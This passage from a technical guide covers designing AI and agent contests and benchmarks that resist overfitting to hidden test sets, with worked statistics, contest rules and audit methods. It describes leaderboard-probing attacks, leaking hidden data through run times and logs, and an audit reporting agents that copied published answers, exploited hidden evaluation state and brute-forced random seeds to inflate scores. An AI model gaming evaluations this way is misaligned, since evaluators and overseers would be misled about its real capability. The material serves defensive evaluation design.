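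A tournament can also choose finalists by their results on several problems. Internshala's listing for the *Topcoder Marathon Match Tournament 2026* describes at least six qualifying matches, after which the top 12 entrants on the combined leaderboard advance to a 24-hour final. Combining results reduces the effect of one lucky match. This format suits a contest that ranks people or general-purpose agents, since a program written for one match is useless in the next.

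### Choosing the number of finalists and the size of the final set

Here is a method for an accuracy contest that uses the earlier formula for the difference between two scores.

1. Decide the smallest true lead that should matter for the prize, δ.
2. Estimate d, the share of items on which exactly one of two good entries is right, from past entries or baseline models.
3. Admit every entry whose feedback score is within 2√(d/n) of the top score, where n is the number of feedback items. If that is more than the organizer can afford to test, raise the cutoff, knowing that this makes it likelier that the best entry misses the final.
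4. Collect N = z²d/δ² fresh items, where z depends on the number of finalists.
5. Announce beforehand that finalists within δ of the winner share the prize.

For two finalists, z is 1.96. Ten finalists form 45 pairs, and the organizer wants the differences for all of them to be right at once. Dividing the 5% error probability among the pairs raises z to 3.26. The table gives the number of fresh items for d = 15%.

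| Finalists | Pairs | Items for a 1-point lead | Items for a half-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,800 | 23,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 11,800 | 47,000 |
| 10 | 45 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 30 | 435 | 22,300 | 89,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 29,200 | 117,000 |

Suppose 200 teams compete on 3,000 feedback items, d is 15% and the top team scores 84.0%. The cutoff is 82.6%, 1.4 points lower, and 14 teams reach it. They form 91 pairs, so z is 3.46, and resolving a one-point lead takes about 18,000 fresh items. If the organizer can label only 10,000, the final can resolve leads of 1.3 points or more, and the organizer should announce that smaller leads count as ties.

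When answers aren't simply right or wrong, as in heuristic contests, the organizer can replace √d with the standard deviation of the two programs' score difference per case. In Topcoder's 2025 final, the provisional leader finished second, with 96.28 against 96.50 (Topcoder's *Marathon Match Finals 2025 Recap* (2025)). If the difference per case had a standard deviation of 5 points, the system test would need about 2,000 cases for that gap to reach two standard errors. With 200 cases, the order of the top two would be close to random.

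Items that every finalist solves don't help rank them. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested three agents on one freshly generated case from each of 41 problem families. The strongest agents scored so close to the maximum that their scores hardly distinguished them. An organizer can estimate d on a small trial batch before the deadline and make the problems harder if d is too low.

### Retiring a used final set

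An organizer who has paid for 18,000 labels will want to reuse them next year, but the published results of the first final reveal something about its items that next year's entrants can use. Suppose the same 5,000 items are used in two finals with 10 finalists each. The worst-case margin in the second final depends on what the organizer published after the first, and can be calculated with the formula for batches of candidates.

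| Published after the first final | Margin in the second final |
|---|---|
| only the winner's name | 2.9 points |
| the full ranking | 4.6 points |
| all ten exact scores | 9.5 points |
| the items and their answers | no guarantee |

With new items, the margin would be 2.4 points again. Ten scores are too few for a strong attack in practice. A majority vote of ten coin-flip lists would gain only about 1.4 points, and to get those scores the attacker would have had to submit only random answers in the first final. The greater danger is that the items leak through released files or forum posts and end up in the training data of next year's models.

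Even without a leak, developers gradually adapt to a test suite by keeping the changes that raise their score on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the strongest remedy as a private mirror, a new set of tasks collected by the same procedure and never released. Such a set is expensive to build, and a lower score on it may only mean its tasks are harder.

When a generator produces the test cases, the organizer can easily replace them, as in heuristic contests. The power-systems benchmark therefore draws its held-out cases from a new private seed. When people have to write the tasks, the organizer can rotate them. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* describes the schedule for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks unrelated to ALE-Bench. About every six months, the organizers move some private tasks into the public pool, where they serve as practice material,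 and retire older public ones. The official ranking uses only the tasks still held out.

New items make it harder to compare winners from different years. To help with this, the organizer can keep frozen copies of last year's finalist programs and run them on the new set. Nobody tuned those programs on either final set, so if they all score about three points lower, the new items are probably about three points harder.

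## Running submitted code on data it has not seen

An entrant who submits predictions needs the test inputs, so the organizer has to release them and can hide only the answers. In a code competition, the entrant instead submits a program, which the organizer runs on inputs that never leave its servers. DrivenData held its first such contest in 2019, and many Kaggle contests now work this way.

### From upload to score

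Gibboni (2021), in *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions*, follows a submission through DrivenData's system:

1. The entrant trains a model on the released data, then tests the prediction program at home in the contest's container, a packaged copy of the software that the organizer will use.
2. The entrant uploads a ZIP file with the trained model and the program.
3. The platform starts a new container with no network access and attaches the hidden test inputs, which the program can read but not change.
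4. The program writes its predictions to a file, and the container shuts down.
5. The platform compares the predictions with the true answers and posts the score.

Without the restrictions in step 3, a program could send hidden data to its author or overwrite the test files. The labels stay off the machine until step 5, so a program that gets around the restrictions still can't find them.

The organizer also limits time and hardware. In the literacy contest, DrivenData's *Code submission format* gives each program four hours, one GPU with 16 GB of memory, and 110 GB of RAM.

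In Kaggle's 2026 contest for game-playing agents, according to ARC Prize, the first run of a submission only checks that the entrant's notebook (a document containing code) works. The entrant then decides whether to use one of the day's submissions on a second run, in which the program plays the hidden games and receives a score.

### What entrants can no longer do

If entrants submit a prediction file, they can label the test inputs by hand. At ten seconds per image, one person could label 5,000 images in about 14 hours, and an agent could use a large hosted model to do it much faster. Gibboni says the test set for TissueNet, a contest on microscope images of biopsies, was small enough to label by hand. Reviewing the winner's code would reveal this cheating, but hiding the images prevents it.

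An entrant can also train on released test inputs, for example by having one model guess their labels and training a second model on the guesses. A code competition stops entrants from doing this on their own computers, but a submitted program could still do it during the run. DrivenData therefore requires programs to process each test item independently. Under its rules, retraining the model with different test data, or with none, should produce the same weights. Stanford AIMS's contest calls the entrant's prediction function once per item and provides no training step, although a program could still store information between calls if the platform didn't restart it.

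Whether such training is a fault depends on the contest. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, credit the top scores of 2024 and 2025 to programs that trained briefly on the worked examples in each hidden puzzle. The ARC Prize allows this because it tests how well a program learns from a few examples.

An entrant who submits a prediction file can change one answer at a time. On a 5,000-item test, correcting the answer to item 37 raises accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, so the entrant can tell from an exact score whether the change was right. In a code competition, the entrant can't see item 37 and can only change the answers to all inputs that share some property.

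### What the score still reveals

The coin-flip attack works even if the entrant never sees the test inputs. A program can scramble each input into a number, using a seed the entrant chose, and answer "yes" if the number is odd. Each seed produces a new list of coin flips, but a given seed always gives the same answer to the same input. After receiving 1,000 scores on 4,000 hidden labels, the entrant can submit a program that recomputes all the lists and combines them as before. It will score about 66%, the same as with prediction files.

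Running submitted code still makes the attack harder in practice. Each query takes a full run, which can last hours, and the final program has to contain the attack. A reviewer would probably question a program with a thousand stored seeds, whereas a file of predictions doesn't show how the entrant made it. The entrant could instead hide the information in the model's weights, which are much harder to inspect.

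The PhysioNet Challenge, a yearly contest on medical signals, makes this harder by also running the training code. Under its *Submission instructions for the 2026 Challenge*, entrants submit their full code, and the organizers build and run it. If the organizers train the model on their own copy of the data, anything the entrant learned from earlier scores has to be in the code, where a reviewer can read it.

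Stanford AIMS uses another defense, scoring each submission on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded AI responses to benchmark questions. Entrants predict whether each response is correct. The table shows the same idea in a simpler contest scored by accuracy, with 1,000 coin-flip submissions. The last column gives the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two candidates that are each 80% accurate, when only one of them is right on 15% of the items.

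| Items used for each score | Gain from majority vote | Error when comparing two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The same 1,000 every time | 29 points | 1.2 points |
| All 10,000 in a larger pool | 10 points | 0.4 points |
| A new 1,000 from the pool of 10,000 | 3 points | 1.8 points |

When each submission is scored on a fresh draw of items, a list that scores well by luck on one draw has little advantage on the next. Comparisons between honest entrants become noisier, because their programs are no longer scored on the same items. An entrant who submits the same program 30 times and keeps the best score would also gain about 2.6 points by luck. Stanford AIMS runs a final scoring pass after submissions close, which can prevent this if it scores every team on the same new responses.

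Some organizers let feedback data count in the final ranking. In one DrivenData contest, staff told wdong that both the public and hidden parts of the test set would determine the winners, and that the platform would automatically select each entrant's best submission. If the test set had 3,000 public and 7,000 hidden items, an 18-point gain from attacking the public part would raise the combined score by 5.4 points.

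### Crashes, run times and logs

A run can return information besides the score. The table gives the most that several kinds of reply could carry.

| Reply | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Finished or failed | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight fixed error messages | 8 | 3 |
| Run time to the minute, four-hour limit | 240 | 7.9 |
| Accuracy on 5,000 items | 5,001 | 12.3 |
| Run time to the second, four-hour limit | 14,400 | 13.8 |
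| Log of 1,000 characters, 64 possible characters | 64¹⁰⁰⁰ | 6,000 |

A submitted program can control how long it runs and what it prints, so it can use both to send the entrant detailed information about the hidden inputs. It can't reveal labels that aren't on the machine, but an entrant who recovers the inputs can label them by hand, and a program tuned to those inputs may do better on them than on new ones. The organizer should therefore also count the bits sent through run time and printed output.

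DrivenData turns logging off for scored runs. To help entrants find bugs, it offers a "smoke test", which runs the program in the same environment on eight audio clips from the training set, with logging on. PreFer, a Dutch contest on predicting who will have a child, uses an artificial dataset for this purpose. According to PreFer's *Frequent errors during submission, and how to debug* (2024), a program runs on the real holdout data only after it passes a test on the artificial data. Entrants can see everything about the test run because it uses no hidden data.

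How much a contest should hide about a run depends on how sensitive the test data is. When the user rasyidstat asked DrivenData for the predictions and intermediate files from a run, staff said that entrants couldn't download them but could log what they needed, up to a maximum length. Staff said they allowed more logging than usual because the test data in that contest was less sensitive.

A short fixed list of error messages, such as "time limit exceeded" and "no output file", is enough. The platform can hide run times by reporting all results at a set hour. DrivenData doesn't count failed jobs toward the submission limit, so getting the one-bit reply in the table's first row doesn't use up a submission. An organizer could fix this by exempting a few failures from the limit and counting the rest.

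### What different contests hide

The ARC Prize changed its design after four contests had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposes separate sets for feedback and final scoring, and the next contest adopted them. It showed live scores on 120 semi-private puzzles, then scored submissions once on 120 private puzzles after the contest closed (ARC Prize, 2025). Teams had to publish their code before they learned their private scores.

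The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries, more than the scores reported in all four earlier contests. Suppose an agent had submitted a different program on each of the contest's 222 days, and each program had a true accuracy of 24%, the winning score that year. With 120 puzzles and independent errors, luck alone would have put the best semi-private score about 11 points above the true accuracy.

A submission may run on the final test items long before anyone sees a final score. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that their program runs through all 240 semi-private and private puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware. If a submission runs on both sets during the contest, a crash or a long run time can reveal something about the private puzzles as well. An organizer can avoid this by running programs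 on the final set only after the deadline.

Secrecy also doesn't help much if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the number-to-color code from an earlier ARC benchmark in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation suspects that leading models had trained on large amounts of similar data. For its newer benchmark of interactive games, it released 25 public games and made the 110 hidden ones deliberately different and harder.

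Other organizers write new problems for each contest. Rute's *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024) quotes an announcement that the second round of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a Kaggle contest, would use 100 new problems. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that the winning team submitted a model every evening and waited five hours for its score on 50 problems.

To win the top prize in AIMO's first round, a team needed at least 47 of 50 on both the public and private leaderboards (AIMO, *The Progress Prize*, 2024). A program that solves 90% of such problems has a 25% chance of reaching 47 on any one set. With enough submissions, an entrant would probably reach 47 on the public set, but a single nominated program would still have a 25% chance on the private set.

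In August 2026, the organizers of the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence kept the tasks for AI entrants secret until each round began. They gave every model six hours for three problems and allowed 50 submissions per problem (IOAI, 2026). People could start a run but not correct the model's work. A model cannot have trained on the answers to new tasks, but it can still use 50 scores on one problem to guide a search. An organization could enter up to three models, so the organizers would have to stop those models from sharing results.

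The Konwinski Prize was a Kaggle code competition for coding agents. The organizers stopped accepting entries in March 2025, then tested them in a final round on software issues from after the deadline.

DrivenData's contest on brain scans for Parkinson's disease scored each submission on existing hidden data, which is the more usual arrangement. According to a topic on DrivenData's forum, the limit was three scored submissions a week, or about 24 over the eight weeks to mid-September 2026.

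| Contest | Hidden data | When the organizer scores it | Queries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, puzzle contest (2025) | 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles | Semi-private at each submission, private once after closing | Daily limit |
| AIMO, second round | New math problems | 50 at each submission, the rest for the final | Nightly in NVIDIA's account |
| DrivenData, Parkinson's scans (2026) | Medical scans | At each submission | 3 a week |
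| Stanford AIMS (2026) | Recorded responses of AI systems | Up to 1,000 at each submission, then a final pass | No number in the listed rules |
| IOAI (2026) | Tasks, until the round begins | At each submission, for six hours | 50 per problem |
| Konwinski Prize (2025) | Software issues from after the deadline | After the deadline | None on those issues |

### Agents that found the answers

Many agent benchmarks lack this isolation, because the agent uses files, tools and often the web while solving the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 such benchmarks in July 2026. An AI judge looked for evidence that the benchmark had exposed something useful to the agent, that the agent had used it, and that the result had received undeserved credit.

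On Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) had such a misleading score. In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. The breakdown was similar for the two models tested.

| Source of the shortcut | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed answers | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| Hidden evaluation state | 5.3% | 8.1% |
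| Fault in the scoring | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| None found | 32.9% | 25.6% |

In AutoLab, another benchmark, the share was 24 of 36. It was under 22% in every other group of runs, and five groups had no cases. These rates can't be compared directly, because Shao and colleagues selected the runs in five groups for looking suspicious. The Frontier Science figure may be too low. In a check against 53 hand-labeled runs, the judge missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions.

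Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the others. The agents hadn't necessarily broken any rule by copying, because searching the web can be a normal part of research. But the scores were misleading because the benchmark was supposed to measure whether an agent could work out the solution itself.

Blocking the network would have stopped most of the copying. Shao and colleagues also describe faults that can occur inside an isolated container, and each suggests a check for code competitions:

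- An empty submission received full marks on one benchmark. The organizer should check that the output is valid before scoring it.
- A speed test used the same inputs for warm-up and measurement, so a program could store its answers during the warm-up and look them up later. The organizer should clear the memory and use new inputs for the measurement.
- An agent reproduced a supposedly random test by trying about 200,000 seeds. A secret seed from a range of 2⁶⁴ values would make that search impractical.
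- A test of cause and effect listed the variables in causal order. A program that exploited the order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables removes the clue.

### Computing costs and failed runs

A code competition shifts the cost of making predictions from the entrants to the organizer. ARC Prize valued the computing power available to each 2025 entry at about $50. If all 15,154 entries had used their full allowance, the computing would have cost about $760,000.

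Training takes even more computing time. PhysioNet's *Submission instructions for the 2025 Challenge* allow up to 72 hours for training and 24 for the validation run. If an agent submitted 1,000 programs that each used the full time, one machine would need about 11 years to run them. Long runs limit queries even without a formal cap. Limited computing capacity can also leave some entries without a score. In a preview contest for the interactive games, ARC Prize planned to score only about ten entries for this reason.

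Large test sets add storage costs. Gibboni lists disks that read from 60 to 2,000 megabytes per second. Reading a terabyte would take 4.6 hours on the slowest disk and about eight minutes on the fastest, more expensive one. Every submission has to read the data again, so slow storage can use up the whole time limit.

Failed runs hurt entrants. One team on DrivenData's forum waited more than 10 hours to learn that its program hadn't produced an output file. In *On running jobs*, Nadya98 asked what would happen to a job that was still waiting at the deadline. Staff replied that they had accepted and run the last submissions, but these had crashed without producing predictions. A fixed error message helps little in such cases, so entrants need a test run that closely matches the real one. It should include a full-sized file of made-up inputs, because a program that handles eight clips may still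 run out of memory or time on thousands.

### Which models can enter

A hardware limit excludes large models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters fills a graphics processor's 16 GB of memory, leaving no room for the calculation itself. AIMO's third round allowed much larger models. A commenter in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025) put its practical limit near the size of gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters.

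A ban on network access also excludes hosted models such as GPT and Claude. To test one, the organizer must send the hidden items to the company that runs it. The foundation behind the ARC Prize therefore divides its hidden games into a semi-private set of 55 for hosted models and a fully private set of 55 for the contest. It accepts a small risk that the semi-private set will leak, and it does not send the fully private set to the companies that run hosted models.

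Stanford AIMS allows programs to call models from five companies through a controlled connection but blocks all other outside traffic and rejects submissions that turn on the providers' web search. Entrants use their own accounts for these calls, which saves the organizer money but sends hidden items through accounts the entrants control. An organizer with more sensitive data should use its own accounts and prevent entrants from seeing the records.

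These limits can make a contest a poor guide to what the best AI systems can do. In 2025, the winning ARC Prize program solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that a system built on the hosted model Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% on the same benchmark at $31 per puzzle. This difference may not last, since four teams in the 2026 contest passed 85% on the private puzzles with programs that could run offline, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*).

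Repeatedly testing large hosted models is also expensive. One evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so 1,000 such evaluations would cost $26 million.

### Tests that outsiders can't inspect

Only the organizers can check hidden items for wrong answers, duplicates or unusual difficulty, so such faults may go unnoticed for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the public evaluation puzzles in the original ARC benchmark were generally easier than the private ones, so entrants couldn't reliably compare their scores on the two.

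The organizers found another weakness by combining the results of all the submissions. In the 2020 contest, the best entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%. All the teams used some form of brute-force program search. *ARC Prize 2024* concludes that this method solves many of the puzzles too easily for them to be a good measure of general intelligence. Any organizer of a code competition can make the same check, because the platform already has every program's answers.

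An organizer can also collect evidence that the items are solvable before using them. For the interactive games, the foundation had ten people try each one and considered only games that at least two of them had completed. Publishing such figures gives outsiders this evidence without revealing the items.

Entrants cannot fully inspect the test items until the organizer retires them, and they have to trust the organizer until then. IOAI promised to release its tasks and datasets within six weeks of the contest so that anyone could rerun the models and look for errors.

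## Testing a design before the contest and auditing it afterwards

An organizer can calculate how a planned contest should behave, test it with simulated entrants, and check afterwards whether the real scores match the calculations. Suppose the organizer has 20,000 labeled items and expects one AI agent to submit 10,000 candidates, each about 80% accurate.

### Three designs for the same 20,000 items

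- In the feedback-only design, all 20,000 items return exact scores, and the highest score wins.
- In the two-part design, 6,000 feedback items return exact scores. The ten candidates with the best feedback scores go to a final on the other 14,000 items.
- In the three-part design, the agent learns only whether each candidate set a new record on 6,000 feedback items, and the replies stop after 20 records. The organizer then scores all 10,000 candidates on 4,000 selection items and sends the best ten to a final on 10,000 items.

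The table uses the formulas from earlier sections, with 95% confidence for the guaranteed margins. The deciding score is the one that determines the winner. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Feedback only | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed margin for the deciding score | none | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Inflation of the deciding score by luck | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Inflation of the feedback score by a majority-vote attack | 21 | 35 | about 3 |
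| Smallest lead an entrant can detect during the search | 0.5 | 1.0 | sees records only |
| True accuracy of an honest winner, above the average candidate | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The luck row assumes that the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent. The last row assumes that the candidates' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, as in the earlier example, so the best of the 10,000 has a true accuracy 2.2 points above average.

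An honest agent does well under the feedback-only design, but the design leaves no untouched items for checking whether the agent was honest. Also, 10,000 exact scores can leak up to 143,000 bits, which is too many to support any guarantee.

The two-part design gives reliable final scores, but an agent that inflates ten feedback scores can fill the final with poor candidates.

The three-part design prevents this because no reply depends on the selection items. With 95% confidence, all 10,000 selection scores are within 4.0 points of their true values. The design also guarantees a margin of 11 points for the record setters' feedback scores, whereas the two-part design guarantees none.

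Honest entrants lose about 0.1 points of true accuracy in return, provided the agent finds equally good candidates with less information. It may find worse ones, because a search that improves in small steps could use up all 20 records early.

The organizer can avoid that risk by returning exact feedback scores and keeping the selection set, which protects the ranking. Record-only replies mainly keep the feedback scores reliable during the search. With 10,000 submissions expected, it is worth setting aside 4,000 items for the selection set.

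All three designs also withhold 20,000 labels that entrants could have trained on. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) raises this objection to the Ladder, which it estimates needs a million items to keep the error within one point. It is hard to measure how much withholding labels hurts entrants' performance. The strongest version of Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system reserved 20% of the labeled data and still reached an average percentile rank of 81.5, compared with 72.7 for the best rival, which could train on all of it. However, their system ran on eight processors and the rival on one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reserving data.

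### Rehearsing with attackers and ordinary agents

A rehearsal tests the scoring server as well as the calculations:

1. Find labeled data of the same kind, divide it as planned, and reserve an extra set that produces no replies.
2. Send 10,000 coin-flip lists through the real server, then submit their majority vote.
3. Run an attack designed for the contest's own reply rule.
4. Let an ordinary search agent work on the task, both with the planned replies and with exact scores.
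5. In every run, record the gap between the feedback score and the reserved score, and whether the leader is a false winner.

Substitute data keeps the real items away from agents that run on another company's models. In step 2, the majority vote should score about 85% on the feedback set under the two-part design and 53% under the three-part design. On the reserved set, it should score 50% under both. If the three-part server returns 60%, it is probably leaking information the organizer didn't intend to release.

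The choice of attack in step 3 matters because a rule can stop one attack and fail against another. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) compares five ways of releasing scores to a simulated attacker, with 20 runs of each. In every run with unrestricted scores, the gap between reused and fresh data was about twice the paper's threshold for a valid result. Scoring each submission on a fresh subsample kept the gap just below the threshold. The Ladder, rounding, and a single release at the end reduced it to zero. But rounding to a whole point had no effect on the coin-flip attack described earlier, so the result for rounding probably depends on the attack and the size of the rounding step.

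The Ladder has a similar weakness. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who builds a model one input variable at a time, each time keeping the variable that produced the last jump in the displayed score. The researchers had shuffled the labels, so no variable could have real predictive value. All ten variables the attacker selected still matched the hidden labels by chance, and the resulting model could strongly overfit those labels. Shuffling the labels is useful in any rehearsal because no gain in score can then reflect real predictive value.

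The organizer should also simulate an attacker with many accounts, each with its own record to beat. With record-only replies, the attacker needs two submissions per account, since the first always counts as a record and the reply to the second shows which of the two lists is better. With 5,000 accounts, the majority vote would gain about 27 points instead of 3. Sharing one record across all accounts prevents this, but weaker entrants would then rarely get a useful reply.

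The organizer can measure the rate of false winners by running each attack 250 times, as Allouah and Duchi did in their router experiments. If no false winner appears in 250 independent runs, the true rate is below 1.2% with 95% confidence. That upper bound rises to 14% if there are only 20 runs, and to 63% if there are three.

Even an honest contest produces some false winners. If two candidates are equally good, the one that leads on the reused items has about an even chance of trailing on the reserved ones. The organizer therefore needs a control in which the same agent receives no replies. Only false winners above the control's rate count against the reply rule.

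Coin-flip attacks take seconds, so 250 runs are easy. A search agent may need a day or more per run, which leaves too few runs to estimate the false-winner rate reliably. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran three searches per task and measured how far the agent's chosen candidate fell below the best one it had found, as scored on the test data. The gap was about four percentile points after 24 hours and slightly smaller after 72. An organizer can compare this gap, and the chosen candidate's score on reserved data, when the agent receives the planned replies and when it receives exact scores.

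### Overfitting, noise or different data

After the contest, the organizer can compare each candidate's feedback score with its final score. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, to expect on 6,000 feedback items with exact scores. The last column is for baseline programs that the organizer wrote before the contest and nobody tuned.

| Cause of the gap | 100 submissions | 1,000 | 10,000 | Untuned baselines |
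|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the luckiest candidate | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | about 0 |
| Majority vote of coin-flip lists | 4 | 13 | 35 | about 0 |
| Feedback items that are 2 points easier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A gap between public and private scores that grows quickly with the number of submissions suggests that the entrant learned from the replies. Plotting the gap for one entrant over time is better than comparing teams, because teams that submit often may also differ in skill. *Kaggle Chronicles* reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel during a contest, though with considerable variance. A steady gap like this suggests easier items or an uneven split more than overfitting.

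A flat plot doesn't rule out overfitting, however. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews a study of SMAC, a program that tunes model settings automatically. Results were often worse on test data than on validation data, especially with about 1,000 examples or fewer, but the size of the drop could not be predicted from the number of search steps.

Suppose the program with the best feedback score gets 86.0% on the 6,000 feedback items and 83.5% on the 10,000 final items. If a single program were chosen in advance and the items were split at random, the gap between its two scores would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a 2.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

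The organizer next checks how far an untuned baseline's score falls. If it falls by 2.0 points, the final items are probably harder, and the remaining half point of the agent's 2.5-point drop is within the noise. If it falls by only 0.2 points, about 2.3 points of the agent's drop came from the search. That doesn't prove that the agent exploited the replies, because picking the best of 10,000 independent candidates could add 2.0 points by luck alone.

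The selection set helps to show how much of the feedback leader's drop in the final is due to luck. No entrant received replies based on the selection set, so if the split was random, the expected drop for its top scorer is nearly all luck. Multiplying that drop by √(4,000/6,000), or 0.82, roughly adjusts it to the size of the feedback set. If the feedback leader falls much further than this, the excess probably came from learning from the replies. A single candidate's drop is noisy, so it is better to average the drops of the top ten on each set.

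The organizer can check the split itself by applying the random-split test from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* to the baselines. Blum and Hardt randomly split the photo-quality contest's private data 20 times, and the real gap in the contest was within one standard deviation of what they found.

Changes in rank are harder to interpret than changes in score, because a tiny difference in score can move an entry several places. *MS MARCO* (2021), which describes a benchmark for search engines, reports a check on 45 private queries, separate from the 5,793 used for the public leaderboard. Across 1,000 resamplings of the queries, the public leader's average rank on the private queries was fourth by one quality measure and third by another.

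That could be overfitting, but 45 queries are too few to tell. Some rival entries may also have been trained on labels from an earlier contest connected with the private queries, which would have improved their ranks even if the leader had not overfit.

### How certain the top places are

Even on a final set that entrants never queried, the winner is usually somewhat lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this luck by resampling the items. For the three-part design, the procedure would be:

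1. Draw 3,981 of the 10,000 final items at random, allowing repeats. (The number is 10,000 to the power 0.9.)
2. Rank the ten finalists on this sample, and note how much the sample winner's score exceeds its own score on all 10,000 items.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(3,981/10,000), or 0.63, because the full set is less noisy than the samples, and subtract the result from the winning score.

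Resampling whole items preserves the similarity between finalists, because every finalist is scored on the same sample. The samples also show how often each finalist comes first.

Xu and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with 500 software tasks and 173 entries. The top two entries were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled rankings, and the third entry came first in 26.4%. New entries raised the benchmark's top score 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

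Resampled ranks can also be used to group entries whose likely ranks overlap. The top group had 13 entries when the intervals covered 80% of each entry's resampled ranks, and 24 when they covered 95%. An organizer should therefore choose the confidence level before seeing who would share the prize.

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73.

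The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of items, and Xu and colleagues list adaptive submissions among the biases it does not cover. It would fail badly on a feedback set that has been attacked, because a candidate that the attack has put 35 points ahead wins every resample, which makes the estimated luck close to zero.

An organizer who publishes rank intervals while the final is still running needs intervals that remain valid however often people look at them. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs such intervals and explains that ordinary ones are valid for only one look at a fixed number of items. Stopping as soon as ordinary intervals seem decisive tends to end the evaluation just when one of them is wrong. It is simpler to fix the number of items and publish the intervals once.

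The organizer can also score the winner on a reserved set that no one has queried, not even in the final. Moving 2,000 of the 10,000 final items into this set would raise the smallest lead that the final can detect among ten finalists from about 1.3 points to 1.4. With 2,000 reserved items, the organizer can reliably detect only drops of about two points or more from the final score. That is too coarse to measure luck, but it can expose a serious leak from the final set, especially if the reserved items are on a separate server.

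### Rebuilding a winner from 128 tokens

A score gap doesn't show how the agent got its result. Bertran and colleagues turned their experiment with short notes, described earlier, into a test for overfitting:

1. A language model reads the log of the search and the best program, and describes the method in at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.
2. A fresh agent receives the description, the training data and some starter code. It never sees the validation data, the original program or the log.
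3. The fresh agent builds and trains the model, and the researchers score it on the validation data.
4. The test flags the original if its validation result is more than 5% better, in relative terms, than the rebuilt model's.

If the original's advantage comes from particular validation examples, it should disappear, because the fresh agent doesn't have them.

Bertran and colleagues applied the test to the 102 checkpoints from their overfitting experiment, each marking a new best validation result in a search. The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints, those with the gap of more than 10% mentioned earlier, and 6 of the other 64.

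They had provoked this overfitting by giving the agents direct access to the validation data. On CIFAR-10, for example, they also cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

Overfitting through returned scores is usually much smaller, and the test could miss it. If the rebuilt model is 80% accurate, the test flags the original only if it scores above 84%. In the worked example, a candidate whose score was two points too high by luck would pass.

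False alarms are also a concern if few entries overfit. If 50 of 1,000 entries were overfitted and the test performed as it did in the experiment, it would flag all 50 and about 89 honest entries, so only 36% of the flagged entries would be overfitted. In the ordinary searches with score-only feedback, descriptions of 64 tokens failed at 3 of 41 checkpoints. All three failures were on image tasks, where the description left out necessary details. An honest entry that combines 150 models would be even harder to describe.

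The support for the test comes more from these experiments than from theory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 128 tokens can carry about 2,100 bits, so the theory guarantees the rebuilt model's score on 5,000 validation items only to within 39 points. The experiments show that the descriptions mattered, because on six tasks, agents given an empty description did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt.

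A single failed rebuild may also be bad luck. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had fresh agents repeat two research searches with real experimental feedback. The agents reached the original result in only 9 of 30 attempts on one task and 16 of 30 on the other. An organizer should therefore try several fresh agents and a longer description before reading a flagged entry's code for signs of cheating. Ning and colleagues fix the number of attempts and the pass mark before the original search begins. Doing the same in a contest would stop an organizer from repeating the test until an unwelcome winner fails.
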